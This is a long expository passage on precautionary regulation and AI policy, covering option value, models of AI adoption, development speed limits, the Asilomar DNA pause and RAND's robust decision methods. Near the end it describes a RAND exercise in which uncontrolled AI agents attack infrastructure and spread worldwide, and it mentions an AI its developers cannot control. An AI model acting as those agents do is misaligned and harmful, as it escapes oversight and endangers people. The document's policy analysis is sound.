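False alarms are hard to identify because when a government acts and no harm follows, the danger may have been imaginary or the action may have worked. People still disagree about how much of the effort to fix computers before the year 2000 was necessary. A regulated substance also tends to stay under suspicion, because companies stop selling it and have little reason to pay for studies that might clear it. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner excluded cases that were still scientifically open, and some of those may be false alarms. Their result of 4 in 88 is the share of critics' examples that survived scrutiny. Estimating the share of all precautionary regulations that were mistaken would instead require a list of those regulations.

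The lessons of past cases also depend on who chose the cases. The Environment Agency's editors asked industry for examples of false alarms for the 2001 volume and found none strong enough to include. Critics of regulation compile lists with the opposite slant. Bommasani and colleagues chose moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Their long cases are tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, and their short ones are successful rules on pesticides, buildings and seat belts. None involves a government that regulated and later found it hadn't needed to.

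Selection bias matters less for measures that would do little harm if the warning were wrong. In the imaginary example, only one ignored warning in five was right, but that is still ten times the 2% threshold for independent testing. The threshold for a ban is 48% when testing is available, so one in five isn't nearly enough, and a reader of the book about delay would support a ban by mistake.

At least one warning about AI may already have been a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and it is still unclear whether it prevented any. Governments could build a less biased record by logging warnings about AI when people make them, with a date and a description of what would count as the danger occurring. Researchers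 could then count the warnings that didn't come true as well as those that did.

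## Deciding whether to act now or wait

Officials with enough evidence to act can still put off the decision until they know more. Waiting delays the benefits of a safe technology and may allow a dangerous one to go on doing harm. But waiting can be the best choice when a step would be hard to undo and better information is coming.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this idea precise in 1974 by analysing the development of wild land, as did Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, by studying a plan to build a ring road around Paris through public forests. Henry showed that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. Because the forest can't be restored once the road is built, the government can keep both options only by waiting. Economists call the value of keeping both options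 open "option value", and ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves it out.

Waiting has option value only if people will know more later than they do now, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out. An official who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what new information they expect and where it will come from.

### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a technology yields 10 a year for two years if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of $0.9\times20-0.1\times100=8$. This is better than not releasing it at all, so the release passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But if a year of research would produce a perfect test for danger, waiting is worth $0.9\times10=9$, because the technology would be released for the second year only if it were safe. The delay gives up an expected 9 in first-year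 benefits and avoids an expected loss of 10, so waiting is better by 1.

Economists use similar names for two different quantities. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow, Fisher and Henry's version measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. In the example that is 9, because without the test a release in the second year would lose money on average and nobody should make it. The version that investment economists use measures the net gain from waiting, which is 1. An official deciding whether to delay needs the net figure, and an advocate of delay who quotes the first figure overstates the benefit of waiting.

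The value of waiting also depends on the chance of danger. Below about 9%, immediate release is best even if a perfect test is a year away. At about 17%, releasing now is worth nothing on average, while waiting is worth 8.3. Waiting therefore gains the most when approval and refusal come out about equal in an ordinary analysis. At higher chances of danger, an ordinary analysis would lead to outright rejection, but waiting for the test might allow the technology to be approved.

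Real tests miss things. If the test catches only a share $q$ of dangers and gives no false alarms, waiting is worth

$$0.9\times10-0.1\times(1-q)\times100=10q-1,$$

which exceeds 8 only when $q$ is above 0.9. A test that catches half of all dangers makes waiting worth 4, half as much as immediate release. A larger possible loss doesn't make that test good enough either. If the loss is below 180, releasing now is better than waiting for it, and if the loss is above 180, the best choice is never to release at all. A weaker test can justify waiting for a technology with a longer life, because a year's delay then costs a smaller share of the total benefit.

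False alarms, by contrast, matter more when the benefits last longer. Suppose a detector catches every dangerous technology but also permanently rejects some safe ones. In the two-year example, waiting is still better as long as the detector rejects fewer than 11% of the safe technologies. If the benefits last ten years, the limit is about 1.2%, because each mistaken rejection loses nine years of benefits.

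For AI, nobody can state $q$ with much confidence, because tests before release are poor guides to later behaviour. This weakens the case for a delay used only to run today's tests. The case is stronger if the delay would produce better tests, but officials then need some reason to think a year is long enough to develop them.

### Learning from a small release

Now suppose no test exists and only use reveals the danger. The developer could release the technology at a tenth of full scale for the first year and then expand or withdraw it. If a small release always reveals the danger, the result depends on how much harm that release can do.

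| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| One-tenth scale first, harm in proportion | 11 | −10 | 8.9 |
| One-tenth scale first, whole loss possible | 11 | −100 | −0.1 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting small is nearly as good as having a perfect test when harm grows in proportion to use. But if a small release can cause the whole loss, starting small is the worst choice in the table, because society takes the entire risk for a tenth of the first year's benefit. In this example, starting small is better than full release only if it puts less than 19% of the total loss at risk.

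A small release must also reveal the danger reliably. If missing the danger leads the developer to expand and cause the rest of the loss, the one-tenth release is better than full release only if it reveals the danger more than 90% of the time. Small trials are often less reliable than that. A fault that affects one user in a million will probably not appear among ten thousand users, and a harm that takes five years to develop won't appear in a one-year trial.

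Staged release of AI works much better for some dangers than for others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the number of people hurt depends on how many use it, and the company can withdraw it. A developer that gives a thousand people copies of a model's weights has in effect released the model to everyone, because any recipient can share them. If a model can help someone make a pathogen that spreads by itself, a single user may be enough to cause widespread harm. For such dangers, even a small public release is not a safe test, so developers have to look for them in closed tests.

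Firms deciding whether to adopt AI face a smaller version of the same choice. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm can pay the full cost of deployment, wait, or run a pilot to learn about its own organisation while leaving the larger decision open. The paper repeats a warning from the management literature that a decision made in steps isn't always a real option. To have one, the firm needs a genuine right to continue or stop, a limit on its losses, and a meaningful decision to make later. Staged release of AI can fail to meet each of these conditions, for instance when customers come to depend on a trial service and nobody is willing to switch it off.

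A regulator that relies on a staged release needs its own access to the pilot results, because the developer may withhold them. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes a developer that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and more expensive changes that are harder to reverse, and that can also temporarily stop publishing evidence about its system.

### Rules and lost benefits can be permanent too

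The argument for waiting can support either side, because "waiting" might mean delaying a technology or delaying the rule that would restrict it. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes two kinds of irreversibility. A power station that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to delay the rule. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time and the damage they cause may be permanent, which is a reason to adopt the rule early.

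Pindyck calculates how long a government should wait if the cost of its policy is entirely unrecoverable and estimates of the damage keep changing. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a level of damage at which the policy becomes worthwhile. Pindyck multiplies that level by $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. If the estimates have no upward or downward trend,

$$\gamma=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{2r}{\sigma^2}},$$

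where $r$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ measures how much the estimates move in a year. With a discount rate of 4% and movements of about 20% a year, $\gamma$ is 2, so the government should wait until the damage looks twice as bad as the ordinary analysis requires. With movements of 40%, it should wait until the damage looks nearly four times as bad.

Those figures are a serious argument for delaying AI regulation only if the assumptions behind them fit it. The calculation assumes that the government can never recover any of the policy's cost and that it learns about the damage whether or not it acts. A duty to test AI models mostly costs money while it is in force, and it produces information that officials wouldn't otherwise have, so neither part of the argument for delay applies to it very strongly. A law that made companies scrap data centres or leave the country would be much closer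 to Pindyck's case. The calculation also assumes that pollution builds up gradually, so the government can still act after it learns more, whereas some AI harms might come too quickly for that.

Rules can also become entrenched, as technologies do in Collingridge's dilemma, and some of the benefits lost to delay never come back.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on the benefits lost by waiting. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people alive today will die of age and disease without some great advance in medicine. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is to reach very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting, but he counts only the interests of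 people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, since those generations would lose everything in an extinction but little from a ten-year delay.

Option value can also be real but matter little. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation, but properly valuing the forests' worldwide benefits justified more. Few studies have measured option value in practice, so nobody knows whether that result is typical.

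### How fast to adopt a technology while learning about it

Economists have built several models of governments that regulate AI while people are still learning what it does. The models lead to different conclusions about whether to slow down, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about where the learning comes from.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If $\mu$ is the chance that the technology is disastrous and $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, then

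$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\,\mu(1-\mu).$$

In their illustration, the chance of disaster, $\mu$, starts at 20% and $\lambda$ is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the new technology first, and the others should follow at an increasing pace. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

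In this model, a better technology takes longer to adopt because the damage from a disaster grows along with the technology's abilities. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters relatively little. Adoption of the faster technology still starts earlier, even though it finishes later. By the model's formula, the first sector should switch in about year 9 with the faster technology and year 18 with the slower one.

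The figures in years are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, which by itself rules out early adoption. Their faster growth rate, 3.8% a year, is also very close to their discount rate of 4%. A permanent loss that grows at 3.8% has a present value of 500 times its first-year size, compared with about 71 times at 2.6%.

Acemoglu and Lensman's main assumption is that society learns about a technology over time at the same speed however few people use it, so it loses little by waiting to learn more. They defend this partly as a simplification and partly on the grounds that people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that society might learn something from early use, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

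*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption, that harm shows up only through use. The chance of noticing it in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI yields 10 in each period, does damage of 30 in each period if it is harmful, and has a 35% chance of being harmful. Adopting it everywhere loses 0.5 on average in the first period but reveals whether it is harmful. If the government can then withdraw it, the second period is worth $0.65\times10=6.5$ on average, and the total is 6. Even a fairly pessimistic government should adopt AI quickly in this case, to find out whether it is harmful.

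If nobody can undo adoption, the same full adoption is worth −1, because people have to live with a harmful technology in the second period too. Adopting at half scale is worth about 1, because it leaves an even chance of noticing the harm while half of the economy can still avoid it. So when AI is irreversible and has to be used before people can learn about it, the best policy in Gans's model is between a ban and unrestricted adoption. In the Project Syndicate article *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans likewise prefers small-scale experiments to a pause.

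Recommending that a staged release start with a small trial assumes that people will learn a lot from the trial, which is less likely under Gans's assumption about noticing harm. In the earlier example, a one-tenth release was worth 8.9 because it always revealed the danger. If it reveals the danger only 10% of the time, as it would in Gans's model, it is worth 0.8, and the best first-year scale is 95%.

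Both accounts of learning are right about some harms. Gans argues that laboratory study works less well when a technology interacts with human behaviour. Schools could test whether a chatbot answers examination questions, for example, but they would learn how it affects students' motivation only after students had used it for some time. But researchers can study whether a model knows how to make a nerve agent without releasing the model to the public. An official could therefore reasonably allow fast adoption in one area and require tests before release in another, which would be impossible if the country set a single pace for all AI.

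### Hard limits on developers who know more

In both of these models the government learns as much as everyone else. In practice the developer usually learns first and has reasons to continue. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, and that a uniform tax doesn't fully solve the problem because it slows every sector without changing the order in which they adopt. For example, a social media company may profit from AI that produces disinformation, so it adopts early even though the damage to society is large. They also show that a government can do better than leaving firms alone by using what they call a regulatory sandbox, which lets less harmful sectors choose freely and keeps the technology out of the most harmful ones until the risk has fallen.

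*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) proposes a limit on how far a developer may go. In its model, the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything, so it chooses the rule with the best result under the least favourable way of learning. Under that rule, the regulator charges the developer at most a fixed fee, leaves it free up to a certain level of development, and then stops it completely.

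Below the limit, further development costs the developer nothing extra, so the rule hardly affects how it responds to news. News bad enough to stop a developer that wants to continue would also make the regulator want to stop. The limit stops a developer that remains just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. A developer can easily stay this hopeful when disasters are rare, because each month without one makes it a little more confident. A tax that rises steadily with development doesn't prevent developers from continuing too long, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the resulting losses can be unlimited.

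The result assumes that the developer always wants to go further than the regulator would, and that development is irreversible. If the regulator learns too, it should move the limit as its own opinion of the technology's safety changes.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) extends the model to include learning both from use and from the passage of time. In this version, the best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a developer can scale up in each period, which changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the rate at which it would expand the technology itself, given only what it knows now. A developer with better information may go more slowly, and in the model this never leaves society worse off. The adaptive speed limit is also the only such rule that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, which matters because companies ignore limits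 they expect officials to drop.

However, the theorem guarantees only that the limit will work as well as the regulator's judgement allows, and a regulator that badly misjudges the danger will set the wrong limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. The rule also shares some of maximin's drawback because it is designed for the least favourable case. A regulator with good reason to think developers learn quickly and honestly could do better with a looser rule.

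### Whether extra time makes AI safer

One reason to wait is to learn whether a technology is dangerous. Waiting can also give researchers time to make the technology safer, which is what most supporters of slower AI development want. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

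*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what such a delay would have to achieve. Proposals for a delay usually set a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe and limit the delay's length so that a rival doesn't take the lead. Whether a government can stay within both limits depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured.

In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if researchers had learned nothing about safety. To meet the ceiling, they would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a developer's computing power devoted to it, the work takes about 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government can accept a 12-month delay, which leaves 30 months for the work. But if safety research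 is only half as productive as Gan supposes, the work takes over 34 months and the government has to break one of its promises.

In this model, slower progress reduces the danger only if the developer uses the extra time for safety research. Part of the danger comes from each month that people spend operating the current AI systems, so slowing down increases that part. Another part comes from each increase in capability, and it stays the same however long the increase takes.

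Under Gan's preferred plan, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research for a while, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, but later. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to keep to the original pace. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for a version of this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% of the total value over five years.

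Those percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75%, so a reader who doubts the judgements should doubt the percentages too. The method is still useful because an official considering a pause can use it to ask how much protection each month must produce, rather than vaguely hoping that time will help. Funders could start trying to measure that protection now. Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from today's models keeps protecting people from later, stronger ones. If it doesn't, an early pause achieves less, and a later one may begin after the worst danger has arrived.

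### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have paused their own work to learn about its dangers at least once. In the early 1970s biologists discovered how to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of the people doing this work were biochemists with less experience of biological hazards than microbiologists. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they could be discussed at an international meeting.

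According to *Trust in Science*, the pause covered only two types of experiment. One would put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The other would combine such loops with DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. Scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread, so a single laboratory accident could cause all the harm.

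About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They replaced the pause with a system of containment. Scientists were to plan containment when they designed an experiment, and to use stronger containment where the estimated risk was higher. Containment could include physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Most of the work could then resume, though the conference advised against a few especially dangerous experiments.

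The seven-month pause produced very little new evidence about the danger, but it gave scientists time to agree on how to continue. Most of the evidence came later, from experiments under containment. In one series, American government researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into laboratory bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which rarely if ever became infected. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had issued strict guidelines in June 1976. It began relaxing them at the end of 1978 and went much further in the early 1980s.

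In terms of the release example, containment moved the experiments from the row worth −0.1 towards the one worth 8.9. With weakened bacteria, a small experiment could no longer easily cause a large disaster, so scientists could learn by doing it. Relaxing the rules also produced evidence that keeping them could not have. Under strict containment, nobody could be sure whether there had been no disaster because the bacteria were harmless or because the precautions were working. After scientists relaxed the precautions and still saw no disaster, it became much more likely that the bacteria were harmless.

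The precautions had drawbacks, and scientists complained about them from the beginning. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 that safety measures would use up grant money and slow the search for ways to control cancer. He thought scientists should accept some risk.

The scientists at Asilomar, which is often proposed as a model for AI, had several advantages that AI companies lack. They had no product to sell. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Many of the scientists depended on public grants, so a funder could make following the agreement a condition of funding. They also belonged to a fairly small profession with its own institutions. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and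 de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that a European association of molecular biologists played a key role in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

Commercial interest in gene cloning was already appearing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. The American guidelines bound only federally funded research, though private firms followed them voluntarily. If the scientists had discovered the danger five years later, some of them would have had to answer to investors.

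In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to develop shared safety protocols. No leading laboratory paused. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that the request was premature, because people have since learned a great deal from stronger systems without significant harm. This experience supports Gans's view of learning from use, although a few years without significant harm are weak evidence about rare disasters. The request was also much broader than Berg's, since it covered all training above a certain level of ability, at companies whose income depended on the next model.

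The release example roughly shows how weak a company's own reasons to wait can be. The developer loses an expected 9 in benefits by waiting for the perfect test, so a self-interested developer will wait only if it would have to pay more than 90 of the 100 if the technology proved dangerous. If it would pay only 10, releasing now is worth 17 to it and waiting is worth 9. Even a conscientious developer gains nothing by waiting if a rival will release the same technology anyway, because the harm still happens and the developer loses a year's income.

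## Testing policies against many possible futures

The invented table of AI policies had four futures, and someone had to score every cell. A real policy depends on dozens of uncertain quantities, which can combine in more ways than any committee could discuss. In Robust Decision Making, the RAND method mentioned earlier, a computer model fills in the table. Analysts run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find what the failures have in common, and try to improve the policy. Lempert lists water planning, energy and coastal protection among the method's uses at RAND.

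The method grew out of an argument at RAND about computer simulations of war. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. The sceptics reasonably wondered what use insight was if it came from a model nobody trusted to predict anything. Steven Bankes later answered that a model that can't predict the future can still show what would follow from a given set of assumptions. By running it many times with different assumptions, a planner can learn which ones make a policy fail.

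### Finding out when a policy fails

Analysts and officials first list the uncertainties outside their control, the policy levers they could use, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures of success. Suppose a ministry is considering a rule that would require developers to let outsiders test AI models before public release. The uncertainties include how fast AI improves and how long developers use new models internally before releasing them. The levers are the timing and strictness of the tests, and the relationships come from a simulation. The main measure is whether a capability unknown to the government causes serious harm.

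The analysts then run the rule through 1,000 futures. Each future combines different values of the uncertainties, and the values for each uncertainty are spread evenly over a range, such as 0 to 12 months for internal use. The rule fails in 200 of the futures. A minister can't do much with a list of 200 failures, so the analysts look for a short description that covers most of them, a step called scenario discovery.

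A common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method, which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It starts with all 1,000 futures, of which 20% are failures. It tries removing a thin slice from either end of each uncertainty's range, such as the 5% of futures with the slowest AI progress or the 5% with the shortest internal use. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures, then repeats on those. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut does little damage.

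The analysts choose where in this sequence to stop. Suppose they stop at a box of 150 futures in which developers use models internally for more than six months and the length of task that AI can complete doubles in under five months. The rule fails in 120 of these 150 futures, so the box has a density of 80%. Its coverage is 60%, because it contains 120 of the 200 failures. Further cuts would usually raise the density and lower the coverage. The analysts can also run the algorithm again on the other 850 futures to look for a pattern among the remaining 80 failures.

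The description suggests a revision, which is to test models before developers start using them internally. Suppose this costs 1 unit more, a failure costs 10, and the revision cuts the failure rate from 80% to 20% in the futures inside the box without changing it elsewhere. If $q$ is the chance that the real future falls in the box, the revision reduces the expected cost of failure by $0.6\times10\times q=6q$, so it is worthwhile when $q$ is above about 17%. Ministers can then debate whether long internal use and fast progress are at least that likely to occur together, which is a much narrower question than how AI will develop. Progress may already be fast enough to meet the second condition, since the latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

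The analysts then check the revised rule against the futures again, because it will have its own weaknesses. For example, early tests might miss abilities that developers add later.

### Taxes, subsidies and 1,611 sets of assumptions

Robalino and Lempert (2000) gave an early demonstration of the approach in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*. In standard economic theory, a carbon tax is the most efficient way to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but governments often prefer to subsidise cleaner technology. Robalino and Lempert asked when it makes sense to do both.

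Their model simulates many producers, who choose among energy sources with high, medium or low emissions. The producers want different things from a technology and learn about a new one by asking others who have used it. The new technology may also become cheaper as more of them adopt it. A subsidy that persuades a few producers to buy early can therefore help everyone who buys later.

Robalino and Lempert compared three policies. The first was a tax of $100 per ton of carbon, rising by 5% a year but dropping back to $100 if the world economy shrank. The second was a subsidy of 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. The subsidy ended when that technology had half the market, or after 15 years if it had not reached a fifth of the market. The third combined the two.

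The model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody knew the right values for many of them. Robalino and Lempert searched for varied combinations of values that fitted the available facts. Each combination had to be consistent with the energy market and emissions of 1995, and no new technology could spread from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. They found 1,611 such combinations, yet the resulting projections of yearly emissions during the twenty-first century ranged from about 1 billion tons to over 30 billion.

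A full comparison across so many dimensions would have been slow to compute and hard to interpret, so Robalino and Lempert used the 1,611 combinations to find which assumptions most affected the spread of low-emission technology. They chose four: how far the technology's cost falls with use, how quickly producers learn from one another, how much producers' preferences differ, and how strongly producers dislike risk. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth and tested the policies on a grid of values for these five, keeping the other assumptions at their averages. They measured each policy's regret, the amount by which world economic output up to 2045 fell short of what the best of the three policies would have achieved in the same future.

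Taxes alone did best when producers were similar, learned little from one another and saw costs fall only a little. When the differences, learning and cost reductions were larger, taxes plus subsidies did better. Subsidies alone were never a good response. Both low and high risk aversion favoured adding the subsidy, while moderate risk aversion favoured the tax alone. If producers hardly mind risk, the new technology will spread anyway, and a subsidy speeds it up cheaply. If they are very cautious, a few bad early experiences can put them off for years, so the subsidy may be needed to get the technology started.

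Robalino and Lempert then asked how confident a government would have to be that early adoption brings large benefits to others before it chose the combination. They put the threshold at about a one-in-three chance, which implies that wrongly leaving out the subsidy costs, on average, about twice as much as wrongly including it.

They also used the computer to search roughly 5,000 combinations of assumptions for counter-examples. Taxes alone were still the better policy when producers did not learn, when they learned only a little and had identical preferences, or when energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other cases, usually where switching technologies was cheap, the results varied so much from run to run that the researchers couldn't tell which policy was better.

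This search varied the numbers in the model but not its equations, which also affected the results. In an earlier version, damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the carbon dioxide accumulated in the air, and the results were less favourable to the combination. The one-in-three threshold also depends on how Robalino and Lempert weighted the possibilities. They divided the probability of large wider benefits equally among five levels of those benefits, so their method needed some probabilities, as Mogensen and Thorstad suspect robust methods generally do.

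### Testing a plan without a simulation

Many ministries have no suitable model and can't afford to build one. They can use Assumption-Based Planning, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and list the assumptions behind it. They then pick out the "load-bearing" assumptions, which must hold for the plan to work, and ask which of those could prove false during the plan's lifetime.

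For each vulnerable assumption, planners look for shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. They also choose signposts to watch, so that they notice when an assumption is starting to fail.

Suppose a government requires outside tests of any AI model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations (individual calculations). The government has to make the assumptions in this table, but it doesn't need to assume that the leading developers will stay American, because the rule would apply to models from anywhere.

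| Assumption | How it could fail | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models need more than $10^{26}$ operations | Better training methods achieve the same with less | Few available | Power to order tests of smaller models |
| Abilities are fixed when training ends | Developers add tools or let the model reason for longer | Approve only the version tested | Test again after major upgrades |
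| The regulator can learn how much computing power a developer used | Developers under-report it or train abroad | Make data centres report large training runs | Test any model that performs like those above the line |
| Testers can handle every model above the line | Computing becomes cheaper and many more models cross it | Hire testers ahead of demand | Use a quick first test to decide which models need a full one |

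The first assumption is the weakest. If training efficiency improves at the rate estimated in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer could match today's $10^{26}$ model with a tenth of the computing power in about 2.1 years (range about 15 months to 3.3 years). The Government Office for Science notes that in January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. A regulator can do little to stop training from becoming more efficient, so it has to rely on the hedge.

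The second assumption is not much safer. The same British report mentions models that reason before acting, and says developers could find better ways to use AI systems even if progress slowed sharply. A model could therefore become more dangerous after passing its test, without the further training that would alert the regulator.

An afternoon of this kind of work can reveal serious gaps in a rule, but not how often an assumption will fail, how much harm would follow or whether a hedge is worthwhile. The method also works only for assumptions that somebody notices, and the people who wrote a plan are often the worst placed to notice them. Military planners sometimes give the job to a "red team", a separate group told to defeat the plan.

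### What officials have tried with AI

The Government Office for Science recommends that departments test each policy against all five scenarios. Officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. They can also test it against shocks, including the failure of policies they had counted on. One suggested shock is that government and developers agree on safety checks, but nobody can evaluate a general-purpose system across all its uses.

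The Department of Health and Social Care used only the three scenarios with very capable AI. It extended them further into the future, discussed them with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry, and compared their effects on patients, staff and equality. The published account describes this procedure but doesn't mention any health policy that the department changed as a result. Because the exercise left out scenarios with less capable AI, it also couldn't show which plans would fail if AI progress slowed. Under Assumption-Based Planning, the department would have listed high capability as an assumption to check.

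It is useful to know if a policy fails in even one plausible scenario. Passing in all five is much weaker evidence that the policy is robust, because it could still fail in a combination the Office didn't write up, such as very capable AI that few people use.

RAND has taken a different approach with its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each exercise lasts two hours and has ten to 16 players, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In the Robot Insurgency exercise, players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who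 is behind it. In the second half, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

RAND ran this scenario four times in 2025, with 50 players in total. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if an AI agent was responsible, they wanted China's help to secure networks. They couldn't easily do both, so they called for better ways to trace such attacks. This finding is partly a result of the scenario's design, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity and then asked the players how to respond. A more informative finding is that many players thought the United States lacked both the means and the plans to deal with an attack by AI agents.

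*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus created with AI causes a pandemic, and states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also weighed whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

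Running one scenario ten times shows how different groups respond to a single future, whereas Robust Decision Making tests each policy against many futures. If one group after another asks for early warning, that is decent evidence of a gap that experienced people would notice in a crisis. It isn't evidence that early warning would stop the pandemic, because RAND writes the second half of the scenario in advance and the players' decisions don't change it. The results also depend on who plays. In the cyberattack exercises, 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and the other 17 were current or former government officials. Girven, writing about the exercises for RAND, fairly describes them as aimed at preparedness rather than prediction, and as valuable evidence of how people reason about AI under pressure.

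In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose a strategy meant to work whatever course AI takes. The United States would concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, without trying to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when the nuclear rivalry became more stable once each side could survive a first strike and so had less reason to fear one.

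The strategy suits a wide range of dates and speeds, since better defences are useful whether advanced AI arrives in two years or in twenty. But it depends on two assumptions. The first is that a country that falls behind can still defend itself, which would be false if the first state to build advanced AI gained an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The second is that the greatest danger comes from rivals. If it came instead from an American system that its own developers couldn't control, defences against foreign weapons would help much less, and because the strategy doesn't slow development, the developers would have no extra time to fix the problem. Analysts could test the strategy against both possibilities before describing it as robust.

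### Does the method lead to better decisions?

There is little direct evidence that Robust Decision Making leads to better policies. Researchers have tested some of its charts and workshops in a few studies, both in laboratories and with working planners. To find out whether the resulting policies are better, they would need to compare many similar decisions made with and without the method, then wait years for the results. Even then, a good decision can turn out badly by chance.

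The climate study shows how hard it is to tell what the method adds. Robalino and Lempert note that Goulder and Schneider had reached a similar conclusion with a conventional economic model, finding that a tax needs a subsidy as well only when research benefits people other than those who pay for it. The new method extended that conclusion to benefits from early use, and gave a rough threshold and a list of exceptions. These additions are useful, but a government following the older study might well have chosen the same policy.

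The strongest argument for the method is probably that it changes what people argue about. In planning for the Colorado River, where several American states compete for water, it helped the parties agree on which conditions would cause shortages, even though they disagreed about how likely those conditions were. A similar agreement about AI would be valuable, but all sides would have to accept the same model.

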